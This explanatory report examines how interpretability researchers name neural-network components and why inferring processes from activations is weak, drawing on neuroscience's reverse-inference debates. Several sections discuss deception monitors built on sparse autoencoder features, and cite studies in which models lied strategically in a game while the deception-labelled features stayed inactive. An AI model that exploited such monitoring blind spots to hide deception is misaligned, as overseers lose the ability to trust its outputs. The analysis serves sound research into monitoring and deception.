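# Reverse inference and the naming of mechanisms in neural networks

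## How a component gets its name, and what the name implies

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. A neural network learns its settings from data, so no programmer has written down what any given part is for. Researchers run experiments to find out, and when they think they know, they give the part a name such as "curve detector", "induction head", "theory-of-mind unit" or "deception feature". Functional labels like these are convenient, but each is also a claim about what the part does, and often a stronger claim than the experiments support. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that the field has commonly treated its hypotheses as conclusions.

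Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty earlier with brain regions. They call one form of it reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is under way because a region associated with it is active. Much of their argument also applies to networks, though networks allow experiments that brain scanners don't.

### Components and tools

In this report, "component" means a neuron, attention head, direction or circuit. As a network processes an input, each of its parts outputs numbers called activations. A neuron is the smallest part and outputs one number. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A direction is a pattern across many neurons, and a layer's activations can point more or less strongly along it. A circuit is a group of parts that together produce some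 behaviour.

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons proved hard to name. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. The sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, is a widely used tool for pulling the patterns apart again. As Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, set it out, it takes a list of activations x and turns it into a longer list h:

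h = ReLU(Ax + a)

Here A and a are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from h, as x̂ = Bh + b. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large values in h, which pushes most of them to zero, so each input has only a few active entries. Each entry of h is a sparse autoencoder feature, and the matching column of B is its direction. The formula has no term for meaning, so the features come out with index numbers, and a person or another AI system has to name them afterwards.

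The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things it can stand for, including single neurons and directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a worse ambiguity. The word sometimes means a piece of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Researchers have already identified the vehicle, but they still have to show what its content is.

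Four other tools recur. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run. Steering changes the network's behaviour by adding a direction to the activations, or by strengthening or weakening one already there.

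In one example of patching, Cirillo and colleagues fed a recording of rain to a network that classifies sounds and replaced one module's activation in the first block with its activation from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. The same swap worked in the second and third blocks. These modules therefore affect the answer, but probably nobody would call one of them "the vacuum-cleaner module", because a swap this early brings in much of what the network has picked up about the sound, whatever the sound is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs.

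### From naming to use

People easily conflate two inferences that involve a component's name. Researchers make the first when they find that inputs of kind X activate component C and so call C "the X component". Later they, or perhaps someone else, make the second when they see that C is active on a new input and conclude that X must be happening.

The philosopher Colin Klein discusses an example from brain imaging in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. A patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. On that basis, Laurent Cohen and colleagues gave it the function of identifying visual word forms. Other experimenters could then treat activity in the patch during a task as a sign that the task involves recognising written words.

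Learning which region responds during a known task is forward inference. The step from activity back to process is the reverse one, and in 2006 Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found it in nearly every imaging paper, his own included. He set the argument out in three steps. For a network they become:

1. On this input, component C is active.
2. In earlier tests, when process X was going on, C was active.
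3. Therefore process X is going on now.

The second step has the form "if X, then C", and the first step supplies C. Concluding X from these is called affirming the consequent, and it is a fallacy because something other than X might also make C active. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives a simple example. One experiment finds that fear activates region Z, and another finds that the sound of a child laughing activates Z too. The original finding still stands, but the second experiment shows that activity in Z was never enough to infer fear.

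The argument would be valid if C were active exactly when X was occurring, but evidence for such a strict link is very hard to find. Poldrack still does not reject reverse inference, because activity can be evidence for a process, and researchers can estimate how strong that evidence is.

Naming a component hides the inference from its activity to what the model is doing. When someone writes "component 512 was active, as it was in 40 of the 50 lies we tried", the obvious question is how often it was active on inputs that were not lies. That question is easier to miss when the sentence is "the deception feature was active", because the name already assumes that the activity indicates deception.

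Klein dislikes the term "reverse inference" because it suggests that the naming is sound and only the later use goes wrong. The visual word form area is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour and read braille. If it does so many things, he asks, "what could possibly justify calling it the visual word form area?" He proposes tying the name to a context. If C performs function F in a certain range of situations, and the new input falls within that range, then activity in C does imply F. This argument is valid, but somebody has to say what the range is and check that the new input belongs to it, and a label of two or three words has no room for that.

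### Three strengths of name

Names also differ in how much they imply. The weakest describe only what a component responds to, such as curves, French text, or the names of cities. Researchers need only inputs and activations to check such a name, but the inputs must be wide-ranging and include many unrelated to the name.

A stronger kind of name describes the operation a component performs. When a text repeats itself, an induction head finds what followed the earlier occurrence and makes the same continuation more likely. A copy-suppression head does roughly the opposite, making the network less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Knowing what activates a head is not enough to establish such a name, because the name also describes the head's effect. Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and what its activity does. Even an ablation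 that disrupts the behaviour shows only that the component is causally relevant, since several different operations could explain the same disruption.

Operation names can also be more or less general. Klein points out that many operating systems have a subroutine for the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. An image program uses it to find detail that compression can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. Each of those descriptions fits only one program, but "converts between time and frequency" fits both. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that a brain region that seems to do many things may likewise need only a more abstract name, and they suggested "sensorimotor integration" for the word patch. Klein replies that an abstract name can be true but useless. A diesel truck's pistons drive it forward, and on some trucks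 they also slow it down when the engine brake is on. A description broad enough to cover both jobs would also apply to everything else under the hood.

The strongest names assign a component to a mental faculty, such as theory of mind, belief or deception. On the standard philosophical accounts that Williams and colleagues report, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false, and to lie is to state a falsehood that one does not believe. A deceiver therefore needs intentions, and a liar needs beliefs and the ability to make statements. Jokes, novels, role play and honest mistakes all contain falsehoods without any lying. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense is controversial, but Williams and colleagues suggest it can be investigated. They describe experiments in which pushing activations along a "truth" direction made models treat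 false statements as true, which is the sort of effect a belief ought to have. Such a result is much stronger evidence of belief than a list of inputs that activate a component.

A component can also be given a faculty name on much less evidence. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model it is a cognitive-neuroscience expert and asks it to classify units, with "belief-related" as one of the options. The prompt supplies each unit's type and the name and description of its function, but no activations. The faculty label is therefore based on an earlier label, and any mistake in the earlier label carries over.

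Some researchers use strong words without intending their full meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a paper that applies words like "deception" and "metacognition" to internal activations "without implying human-like neural mechanisms, consciousness, or philosophical equivalence". The disclaimer is reasonable, but it leaves readers to guess which implications of the words still apply, and a reader who wants to catch a lying model needs at least one of them.

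### Wishful mnemonics

AI had its own version of this argument thirty years before Poldrack's paper. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of several bad habits in his field, which he admitted to sharing, as Paine (2009) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. One habit was using what McDermott called wishful mnemonics, names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their hand-written AI programs. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND begs the question and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and seeing whether the researcher could still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding.

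The habit continued after those programs, and Mitchell's later examples include IBM's claim that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She grants that experts may use such words as shorthand, but thinks the shorthand can affect how they see their own systems. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so.

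A label on a network component differs somewhat from McDermott's case. The researcher who named his code UNDERSTAND was expressing a hope about something he had just written. Researchers call something a "deception feature" after looking at activations, so the label rests on at least some observation. But McDermott's researcher could read his own loop line by line, and nobody can read a trained network that way. McDermott's remedy, a neutral name such as G0034, is easier to apply now than it was in 1976, because every sparse autoencoder feature already has an index number. Researchers could report their results under that number and let readers judge which word the results support.

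### An invented "deception" feature

Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a language model, and one of the thousands of features they get is feature 7012. They run a large collection of text through the model and pull out the twenty passages on which the feature is most active. Nearly all come from transcripts in which somebody lies: a suspect under questioning, a salesman with a faulty car, a chatbot that denies something it did. They give the passages to a second language model, which labels the feature "deception". The example is invented, but the procedure is common.

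Suppose a company builds a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the "deception" feature is active in its model. Every alarm is a reverse inference. The twenty passages support, at most, a name of the weakest kind, namely that very strong activity goes with text in which someone lies. The alarms are justified only if "deception" is a faculty name and the feature's activity means that the model itself is trying to mislead. A model may well activate the feature while deceiving nobody, for example when it summarises a fraud trial, writes a detective story or warns a customer about a scam.

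If the monitor didn't flag a passage, that would also be poor evidence of honesty, because the researchers don't know what share of lies activate the feature. They picked the passages that activated it most and then noticed the lies, rather than collecting lies and counting how many activated it. Because they looked only at the highest activations, they also don't know what kinds of passages activate it moderately.

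*The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined how features from GemmaScope, a collection of sparse autoencoders, behaved while language models lied strategically in a game. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the examples of deception. Only one of the expected features, labeled "secrecy in interactions", reliably became active. The labels may have been wrong, or the models may not have represented what they were doing as deception. The result doesn't show which, but in either case a monitor that relied on the deception labels would have missed most of the lies.

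Labels can still help in building a monitor. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) searched the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features for words like "lie" and "deceit", selected 1,598 features, and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on their activity. The labels determined only which features were included, and training set the weights, so a feature with a misleading label could end up with a weight near zero. The company that watches feature 7012 has skipped the training, so its monitor depends entirely on that feature's label being right.

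## How much an activation tells us about a process

Suppose the label on feature 7012 is roughly right, and the feature is active more often when the model is deceiving someone than when it isn't. The company still has to decide how much a single alarm should raise its confidence that the model is being deceptive. Poldrack worked out this calculation for brain regions in 2006, and it applies unchanged to network components.

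### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Poldrack introduces the rule with a weather example in which 30 of every 100 days are cloudy, 20 are rainy, and it never rains from a clear sky. Then 20 of the 30 cloudy days are rainy, so the chance of rain on a cloudy day is 0.67. The more often clouds appear on dry days, the weaker they are as evidence of rain.

For a component, let C mean that it is active and X that some process is under way. P(X) is the probability of the process before anyone looks at the component, known as the prior. P(C | X) is the probability that the component is active when the process is under way, which is what forward inference estimates. A reverse inference needs P(X | C), the probability of the process given the activity, known as the posterior. There are two ways to write the probability that X and C occur together, and they must be equal:

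P(X | C) P(C) = P(C | X) P(X)

Divide both sides by P(C). Since the component can be active either with the process or without it, P(C) is the sum of those two cases, which gives

P(X | C) = P(C | X) P(X) / [P(C | X) P(X) + P(C | not X) P(not X)]

People tend to leave out P(C | not X), the rate at which the component is active when the process is absent. Its importance is easier to see in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). If you write the same formula for "not X" and divide one by the other, the long denominator cancels:

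P(X | C) / P(not X | C) = [P(C | X) / P(C | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The fraction in the first square brackets is the Bayes factor, the number by which seeing the activity multiplies the odds of the process. A factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong, by a convention that Poldrack traces to Harold Jeffreys.

Poldrack tried this on one of the field's most familiar inferences, that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed both the sounds and the meanings of words. He then counted how many comparisons reported activity inside the cube.

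| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these rates, about 2.3. Someone who gave language a probability of 0.5 beforehand should therefore raise it to 0.69, a modest increase.

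In the same table, 199 of the 365 comparisons in which the region was active had nothing to do with language, so a comparison drawn at random from those 365 would involve language only 45% of the time. Inactivity is even less informative. The region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons, so finding it inactive would lower an even prior only to 0.47.

The result also depends on the size of the region. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for a 12 mm cube, and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. With a prior of 0.5, the smallest cube gives a posterior of 0.82 and the largest 0.63. Broca's area as researchers often define it has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so many published inferences from it are probably near the weak end of this range. In neural networks, however, a direction spread over many neurons may be more selective than any one of them, so the smallest parts may not be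 the best ones for interpretability researchers to study. Poldrack similarly suggested that a set of brain regions working together might indicate a process better than one region does.

Experimenters have little control over selectivity, but they can raise the prior by choosing a task that very likely involves the process or by collecting other evidence. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas engage emotion. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people also took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate. Impersonal dilemmas showed the opposite pattern. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, the response times support the inference from brain activity.

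### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the company's feature 7012 is active (above some threshold) on 90% of transcripts in which the model deceives and 5% of those in which it is honest. The Bayes factor is then 90/5 = 18, which is much higher than any Poldrack found for Broca's area and counts as "strong" on Jeffreys's scale.

The researchers test the feature on a balanced set, half deceptive and half honest. When it is active, the probability of deception is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. The company then installs the monitor in a product where, say, 1% of transcripts are deceptive. Out of 10,000 transcripts, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged transcripts, or 15%, are deceptive. If one transcript in a thousand were deceptive, the figure would be under 2%. The feature is the same in the test and the product, and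 the percentage falls only because the base rate of deception is lower in the product.

For half its alarms to be real at a base rate of 1%, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% without missing any more lies. For 95% of them to be real, as in the balanced test, it could falsely flag only about one honest transcript in two thousand. The company couldn't confirm a rate that low using a balanced test set with a few hundred honest transcripts.

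Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists judge reverse inferences sometimes by the posterior and sometimes by the Bayes factor, without discussing how the two relate. Philosophers of science distinguish how well supported a hypothesis is after the evidence, which the posterior measures, from how much the evidence increased that support, which the Bayes factor measures. Here the Bayes factor is high and the posterior is low, since the alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 18 but deception is still unlikely. The feature may be excellent evidence for a company deciding which transcripts a person should read, since reading 585 of them instead of 10,000 would catch 90 lies out of 100, but it's terrible evidence for a company that wants to shut down a model after one alarm.

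The 5% is also an average over the honest transcripts the researchers collected, so the Bayes factor of 18 depends on that collection as well as on the feature. If the feature responds strongly to text about lying, it might be active on 60% of the honest transcripts at a firm that investigates insurance fraud. The Bayes factor there would be 90/60 = 1.5, and the alarm would be nearly useless even before accounting for the base rate.

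The feature can predict deception well without playing any part in producing it. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which treats activity as a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which treats it as the mechanism that carries out the process. He complains that many studies offer evidence for prediction and then seem to claim function. A reliable sign is enough for monitoring, but a researcher who calls 7012 "the deception feature" and expects the model to stop lying when someone turns it off is making a functional claim, which the 90% and 5% figures don't support.

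### Defences of reverse inference

Since the evidence depends on the collection of text or tasks, one response is to hold that collection fixed. The psychologist Florian Hutzler proposed estimating the strength of a reverse inference within a single task. Every probability in Bayes' rule is then conditional on the task, and P(C | not X) no longer averages over everything a brain might do in a scanner. Activity in a region that responds in dozens of unrelated tasks may still be a good sign of one process when, for instance, all the participants are reading words.

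Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis. He had already noted that the prior depends on the task, and he disliked the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which he said he would never use in a review. But he objected that hardly anyone makes reverse inferences this way. Researchers usually make them when a task unexpectedly activates a region, and then they have no earlier data from the same task to condition on.

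This seems right about neuroscience as Poldrack describes it, and partly right about networks. A company that deploys a model for one narrow job can measure the rates in transcripts from that job. It can't measure them for the situations that would worry it most, in which the model does something nobody has seen it do before.

The philosopher Edouard Machery defends reverse inference by dropping the prior, the estimate of how often a process occurs. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that he recasts the inference in "likelihoodist" terms, asking only whether the activity is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If a region is active in 40% of tasks that engage process A and 10% of those that engage process B, then activity favours A over B by four to one, however probable A and B seemed beforehand.

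Comparing two definite hypotheses also avoids a problem with P(C | not X). "Not X" covers every process other than X, and the rate of activity under it depends on how common each of those processes is, so even a Bayes factor for X against "not X" depends on base rates. But a comparison of two hypotheses supports a conclusion about only those two. Activity in feature 7012 may favour "the model is deceiving" over "the model is answering honestly about the weather" by a huge margin, and hardly at all over "the model is writing a detective story". A likelihoodist can say exactly how the evidence bears on each pair, but the company wanted to know whether its model was lying, and answering that requires a prior.

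Calzavarini and Cevolani defend reverse inference by arguing that researchers often don't mean it to settle a question. They draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. Strong abduction gives a reason to accept the best available explanation, while weak abduction only identifies explanations worth testing. They think critics have refuted some strong reverse inferences and then wrongly dismissed the weak ones as well.

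Two studies show what researchers can find through weak inference. Pauli and colleagues used a database to look at the striatum, a deep brain structure that researchers had mostly linked to reward and movement, and found that activity in one part of it was associated with articles about working memory and arithmetic. They suggested that others had missed this because studies of those abilities mostly report activity in the cortex. Genon and colleagues found that activity in one patch of the premotor cortex was associated with explicit long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. Nobody had a name for what these share, so Genon and colleagues guessed at an underlying operation, which they later described as sequential processing.

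If someone had looked only at the deception experiments, they could have named that patch a "deception area". Reverse inference takes little effort and is often a useful source of hypotheses. An automatic label on a sparse autoencoder feature is useful in the same way, provided that somebody then tests it. But labels such as "sequential processing" and "deception" look the same on a diagram whether they are guesses or results.

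### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate "selective for pain"?

The most heated argument over a strong reverse inference concerned the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip near the midline of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, emotion, working memory, the detection of conflicts between responses, and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) looked for the best general account of its function.

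They began with Poldrack's complaint, arguing that earlier claims about the region relied on forward inference. To infer mental processes from brain activity instead, they used Neurosynth, a tool built by Tal Yarkoni and others that scans published articles for frequent words and reported brain coordinates. It then estimates how activity at a location relates to the use of a word such as "pain", which stands in for a mental process. At the time, the database covered 10,903 studies.

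Lieberman and Eisenberger chose eight points along the region and compared four terms: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). "Pain" had a statistically significant link with activity at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. At each of those seven points, "pain" also scored significantly higher than the other three terms. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" ranked first at six points. They concluded that pain was the only process one could reliably infer from activity in the region.

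They acknowledged that Neurosynth counts words without checking how an article uses them, treats increases and decreases in activity alike, and reflects researchers' habit of reporting activity where they expected it. They also noticed that many articles seem to use "dACC" for the wrong place, since activity in articles using that term peaked in the neighbouring supplementary motor area.

Yarkoni argued in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, and at greater length in *Still not selective* (2015), that his own tool couldn't support the conclusion. Lieberman and Eisenberger had based their tests on z-scores, which measure how surprising the data would be if the word and the activity were unrelated. They preferred z-scores because small samples are less likely to inflate them. But a large z-score means only that there is very probably some association. The probability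 of pain given the activity could still be 95% or 25%.

That requires a prior, and Neurosynth's default is 0.5 for every term. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew this, and warned readers not to take a posterior of 0.82 as an 82% chance. Taken literally, the default means that half of all studies concern pain, half concern memory, and so on for hundreds of terms, but "pain" appeared in about 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in about 16%. With a prior of 0.5, Yarkoni's maps for pain showed posteriors of roughly 70 to 90%. With a prior of 3.5%, they peaked at 15 to 20% in the posterior insula, and most of the dorsal anterior cingulate stayed at or below 10%. The posterior there was much higher for "motor", which appeared in about 18% of studies, than for pain.

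Yarkoni's numbers allow a rough estimate of the Bayes factor. Going from 3.5% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 3, which is Jeffreys's border between weak and moderate evidence. So activity in the region can raise the probability of pain more than that of movement, even though movement remains more likely. The dispute was partly about whether the "best" interpretation is the process whose probability rises most or the one that is most probable given the activity.

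*Pain in the ACC?*, a letter by Wager, Atlas and colleagues including Poldrack and Yarkoni, checked the result without relying on word counts. They found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to identify each study's topic. Pain was the topic of 12%. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, gives their figures for other topics: 8% for language, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 19% for attention. Half the studies concerned some form of cognition. The letter also cites recordings from individual cells, in which only a small minority of neurons in the region relate to pain. Wager and colleagues doubt that one or two words could ever describe what some 550 million neurons do.

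In a reply on Lieberman's blog, which Yarkoni quotes at length, Lieberman and Eisenberger said that critics had read too much into "selective". They had meant only that pain was a more reliable source of activity than the other terms of interest, and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated". They said they had wanted to see whether evidence for the inference had accumulated, and that comparing effect sizes was a different question. They had left out fear and autonomic responses, such as changes in heart rate, because they saw these as part of the same family of distress-related processes as pain. They later published a reply to Wager and colleagues as well, with a title that refers to "posterior probabilities with fair priors".

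They had a point about priors. How often pain appears in the literature depends on what scientists choose to study, and Yarkoni allows that pain could be ten times as common in life as in his database. With a prior of 35%, the same threefold increase in the odds would make pain about 62% likely. But this is a reason to specify which situation the prior describes. It doesn't justify a prior of 0.5 or a general claim that activity in this region means pain.

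Their account of "selective" is harder to defend. If a region counts as selective for a function whenever its association with that function is stronger than with the alternatives a researcher chooses, then other researchers could use Neurosynth to call the same region selective for fear, or for reward, by leaving pain out. Yarkoni proposes a stricter standard, under which the region must have a strong association with the function and a negligible one with all the other readily available candidates, and researchers must make a real effort to include the main candidates in the literature. This is demanding, but a "deception" feature would easily pass the looser test if it were compared only with features for French and for cooking.

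### When the right process is not on the list

Yarkoni's standard still depends on the list of candidate processes containing the right one. Researchers call such a list a cognitive ontology, meaning the set of processes that the mind has according to a theory. BrainMap's categories for cognition included "memory", "attention", "reasoning" and "language", with a few subdivisions. Poldrack considered these coarse categories one of the main limits of his own analysis. His table estimates whether an experiment was about language, not whether the brain was carrying out a specific process, such as holding a word in mind or choosing between two words.

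Gessell (2021) tells a story about a researcher named Hermann who sets out to find the brain regions behind every major construct in Kant's psychology. Using the same methods as everyone else, he easily finds neural correlates for the faculty of judgment. Real scans would give the same result, because some tasks call for more judgment than others and some regions will be more active during them. These differences will be statistically significant whether or not the brain has a faculty of judgment.

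Price and Friston, who wanted a more abstract name for the word patch, made the serious version of this argument in 2005. Tasks that any traditional theory would keep apart, such as reading braille and deciding whether words rhyme, activate the same regions, so perhaps the traditional list of processes is wrong. According to an entry in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the most radical critics compare today's categories to those of alchemy, and Poldrack and his collaborators have proposed rebuilding them from data. Others reply that nobody should expect one region per process. There is no "tennis forehand area", because a forehand combines many simpler operations, and even a simple operation might involve several regions or depend on what the rest of the brain is doing.

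If Price and Friston are right that a region has one sufficiently abstract function, reverse inference becomes easy because the region performs that function whenever it is active. Klein's objection about the truck's pistons applies here too. The disagreement affects which name to choose, but both sides accept that a bad list leads to bad names.

Suppose feature 7012 has nothing to do with deceiving and instead responds to accusations. It is active on 95% of transcripts in which somebody accuses somebody else and on no others. Suppose also that the researchers' deceptive transcripts come mostly from interrogations and disputes, so that 18 out of 19 contain an accusation, while only 1 out of 19 honest transcripts does. The feature will then be active on 90% of the deceptive transcripts (0.95 × 18/19) and on 5% of the honest ones (0.95 × 1/19). These figures, and the resulting Bayes factor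 of 18, are the same ones that seemed to support "deception", so we cannot tell from them which of the two the feature responds to. More transcripts of the same kinds would only confirm the figures.

Bayes' rule assigns probabilities only to the hypotheses someone has listed. If the list contains only "deceptive" and "honest", "accusation" gets no probability. To test it, a researcher must first think of accusation as a possibility, then collect honest transcripts that contain one and deceptive transcripts that don't. No calculation on the original set would have suggested this hypothesis, but someone who read the false alarms might well have noticed it.

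### Counting activations in a network

Interpretability researchers have much better data than Poldrack had. His rates came from whatever experiments people had chosen to run and publish, and the borders of a brain region vary from person to person. Researchers studying a network can identify a component exactly, record how active it is on millions of inputs, and get identical results when they repeat the measurements. They can also calculate a separate Bayes factor for every level of activity, rather than just for "active" and "not active".

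A company can also count how often the feature is active across all its live traffic, including transcripts that nobody has read. If the rates of 90% and 5% held there and the feature was active on 5.85% of transcripts, the company could infer that 1% were deceptive, because 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to find out how often people are in pain. But the company's estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the feature was active on 5.85% of honest live transcripts instead of 5%, the same count would be consistent with no deception.

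The company cannot read off the network whether the model was deceiving anyone, so someone has to judge each transcript before the 90% and the 5% can be calculated. Roskies (2025), in *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, argues that reverse inference doesn't deserve its bad reputation, and that forward inference, which most neuroscientists regard as straightforward, is more problematic than they recognise. She suggests using artificial neural networks to work on the difficulty. Their activations are easy to measure, but forward inference also requires knowing which process was under way, and a network helps less with that than one might hope.

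Suppose a second language model labels the transcripts. It correctly labels 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly labels 2% of the honest ones as deceptive. If 1% of all transcripts are deceptive, only 31% of those it labels deceptive really are. If its mistakes are unrelated to feature 7012, a feature that is truly active on 90% of deceptive transcripts will appear to be active on about 32% of them. Running another ten million transcripts will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it.

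If the labeller's mistakes are correlated with the feature's activation, they can make the feature look like a better detector of deception than it is. For example, a labeller that is quick to mark text about fraud as deceptive will agree with a feature that responds to text about fraud. Researchers can avoid using a labeller by instructing a model to lie, or by putting it in a game that rewards lying, and counting every resulting transcript as deceptive. They then know the instruction or the rules of the game for certain, but they still have to find out whether the model deceived, played a part or misunderstood.

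## Names taken from what activates a component

Researchers usually name a component the way feature 7012 was labeled, by starting with the inputs that activate it most. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read examples of each, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

### Describing and scoring

Researchers record how active the component is on each token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. A person or a language model then describes what the passages with the highest activity have in common, and the researchers score the description by how well it predicts where else the component is active.

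*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways of scoring a description of a component. In the original method, published by Steven Bills and colleagues in 2023, a language model uses only the description to predict the component's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues later proposed two tests that need less. In detection, a judge model reads the description and picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the judge picks out the passages where the marked tokens activate the component. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct passage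 above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

A plainly wrong label will do badly on these tests; for example, a judge given the label "cooking" for a feature that responds to French will pick the wrong passages. But the score also depends on which inactive passages the judge has to tell apart from the active ones. If, as before, the invented feature 7012 responds to accusations rather than lies, and the inactive passages are a random sample of web text, a judge with the label "deception" will do almost as well as one with the label "accusation". This is because hardly any of the inactive passages contain a lie or an accusation.

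The top examples also cover very little of a component's range. At its rate in the company's live traffic, feature 7012 would be active on 58,500 out of a million transcripts, but the labeller read twenty passages.

The procedure is also limited because all the passages come from the text collection the researchers happened to use, and because it doesn't measure the component's effect on the network's output.

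### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google Research ran into the problem with the choice of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), while investigating whether single neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, had meanings that people could recognise. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top questions were about the meanings of songs.

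The group then tried 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. The sentences that activated the neuron most opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a football stadium or a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, people took things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. The network was the same each time. If the group had stopped at Quora, they would have called this a song-meaning neuron and had convincing examples to support the name.

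To see how common this was, two annotators noted any pattern they found in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random draw. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
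|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that people will see a pattern in anything, although in another 38% of the random draws one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not. A pattern is nearly six times as likely in a neuron's top sentences as in a random draw. But in these small samples it is no more likely for a neuron than for a random direction, so finding a pattern gives a Bayes factor of about 1 for "this is a unit the network uses" against "this is an arbitrary direction."

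The group's explanation is mainly that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and that each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, so a simple classifier could tell the study's four datasets apart with high accuracy. Within one dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together in that space and so to resemble each other. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different part of the space. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. For most pairs of datasets, every top-ten sentence in one activated the neuron less than every top-ten sentence in the other.

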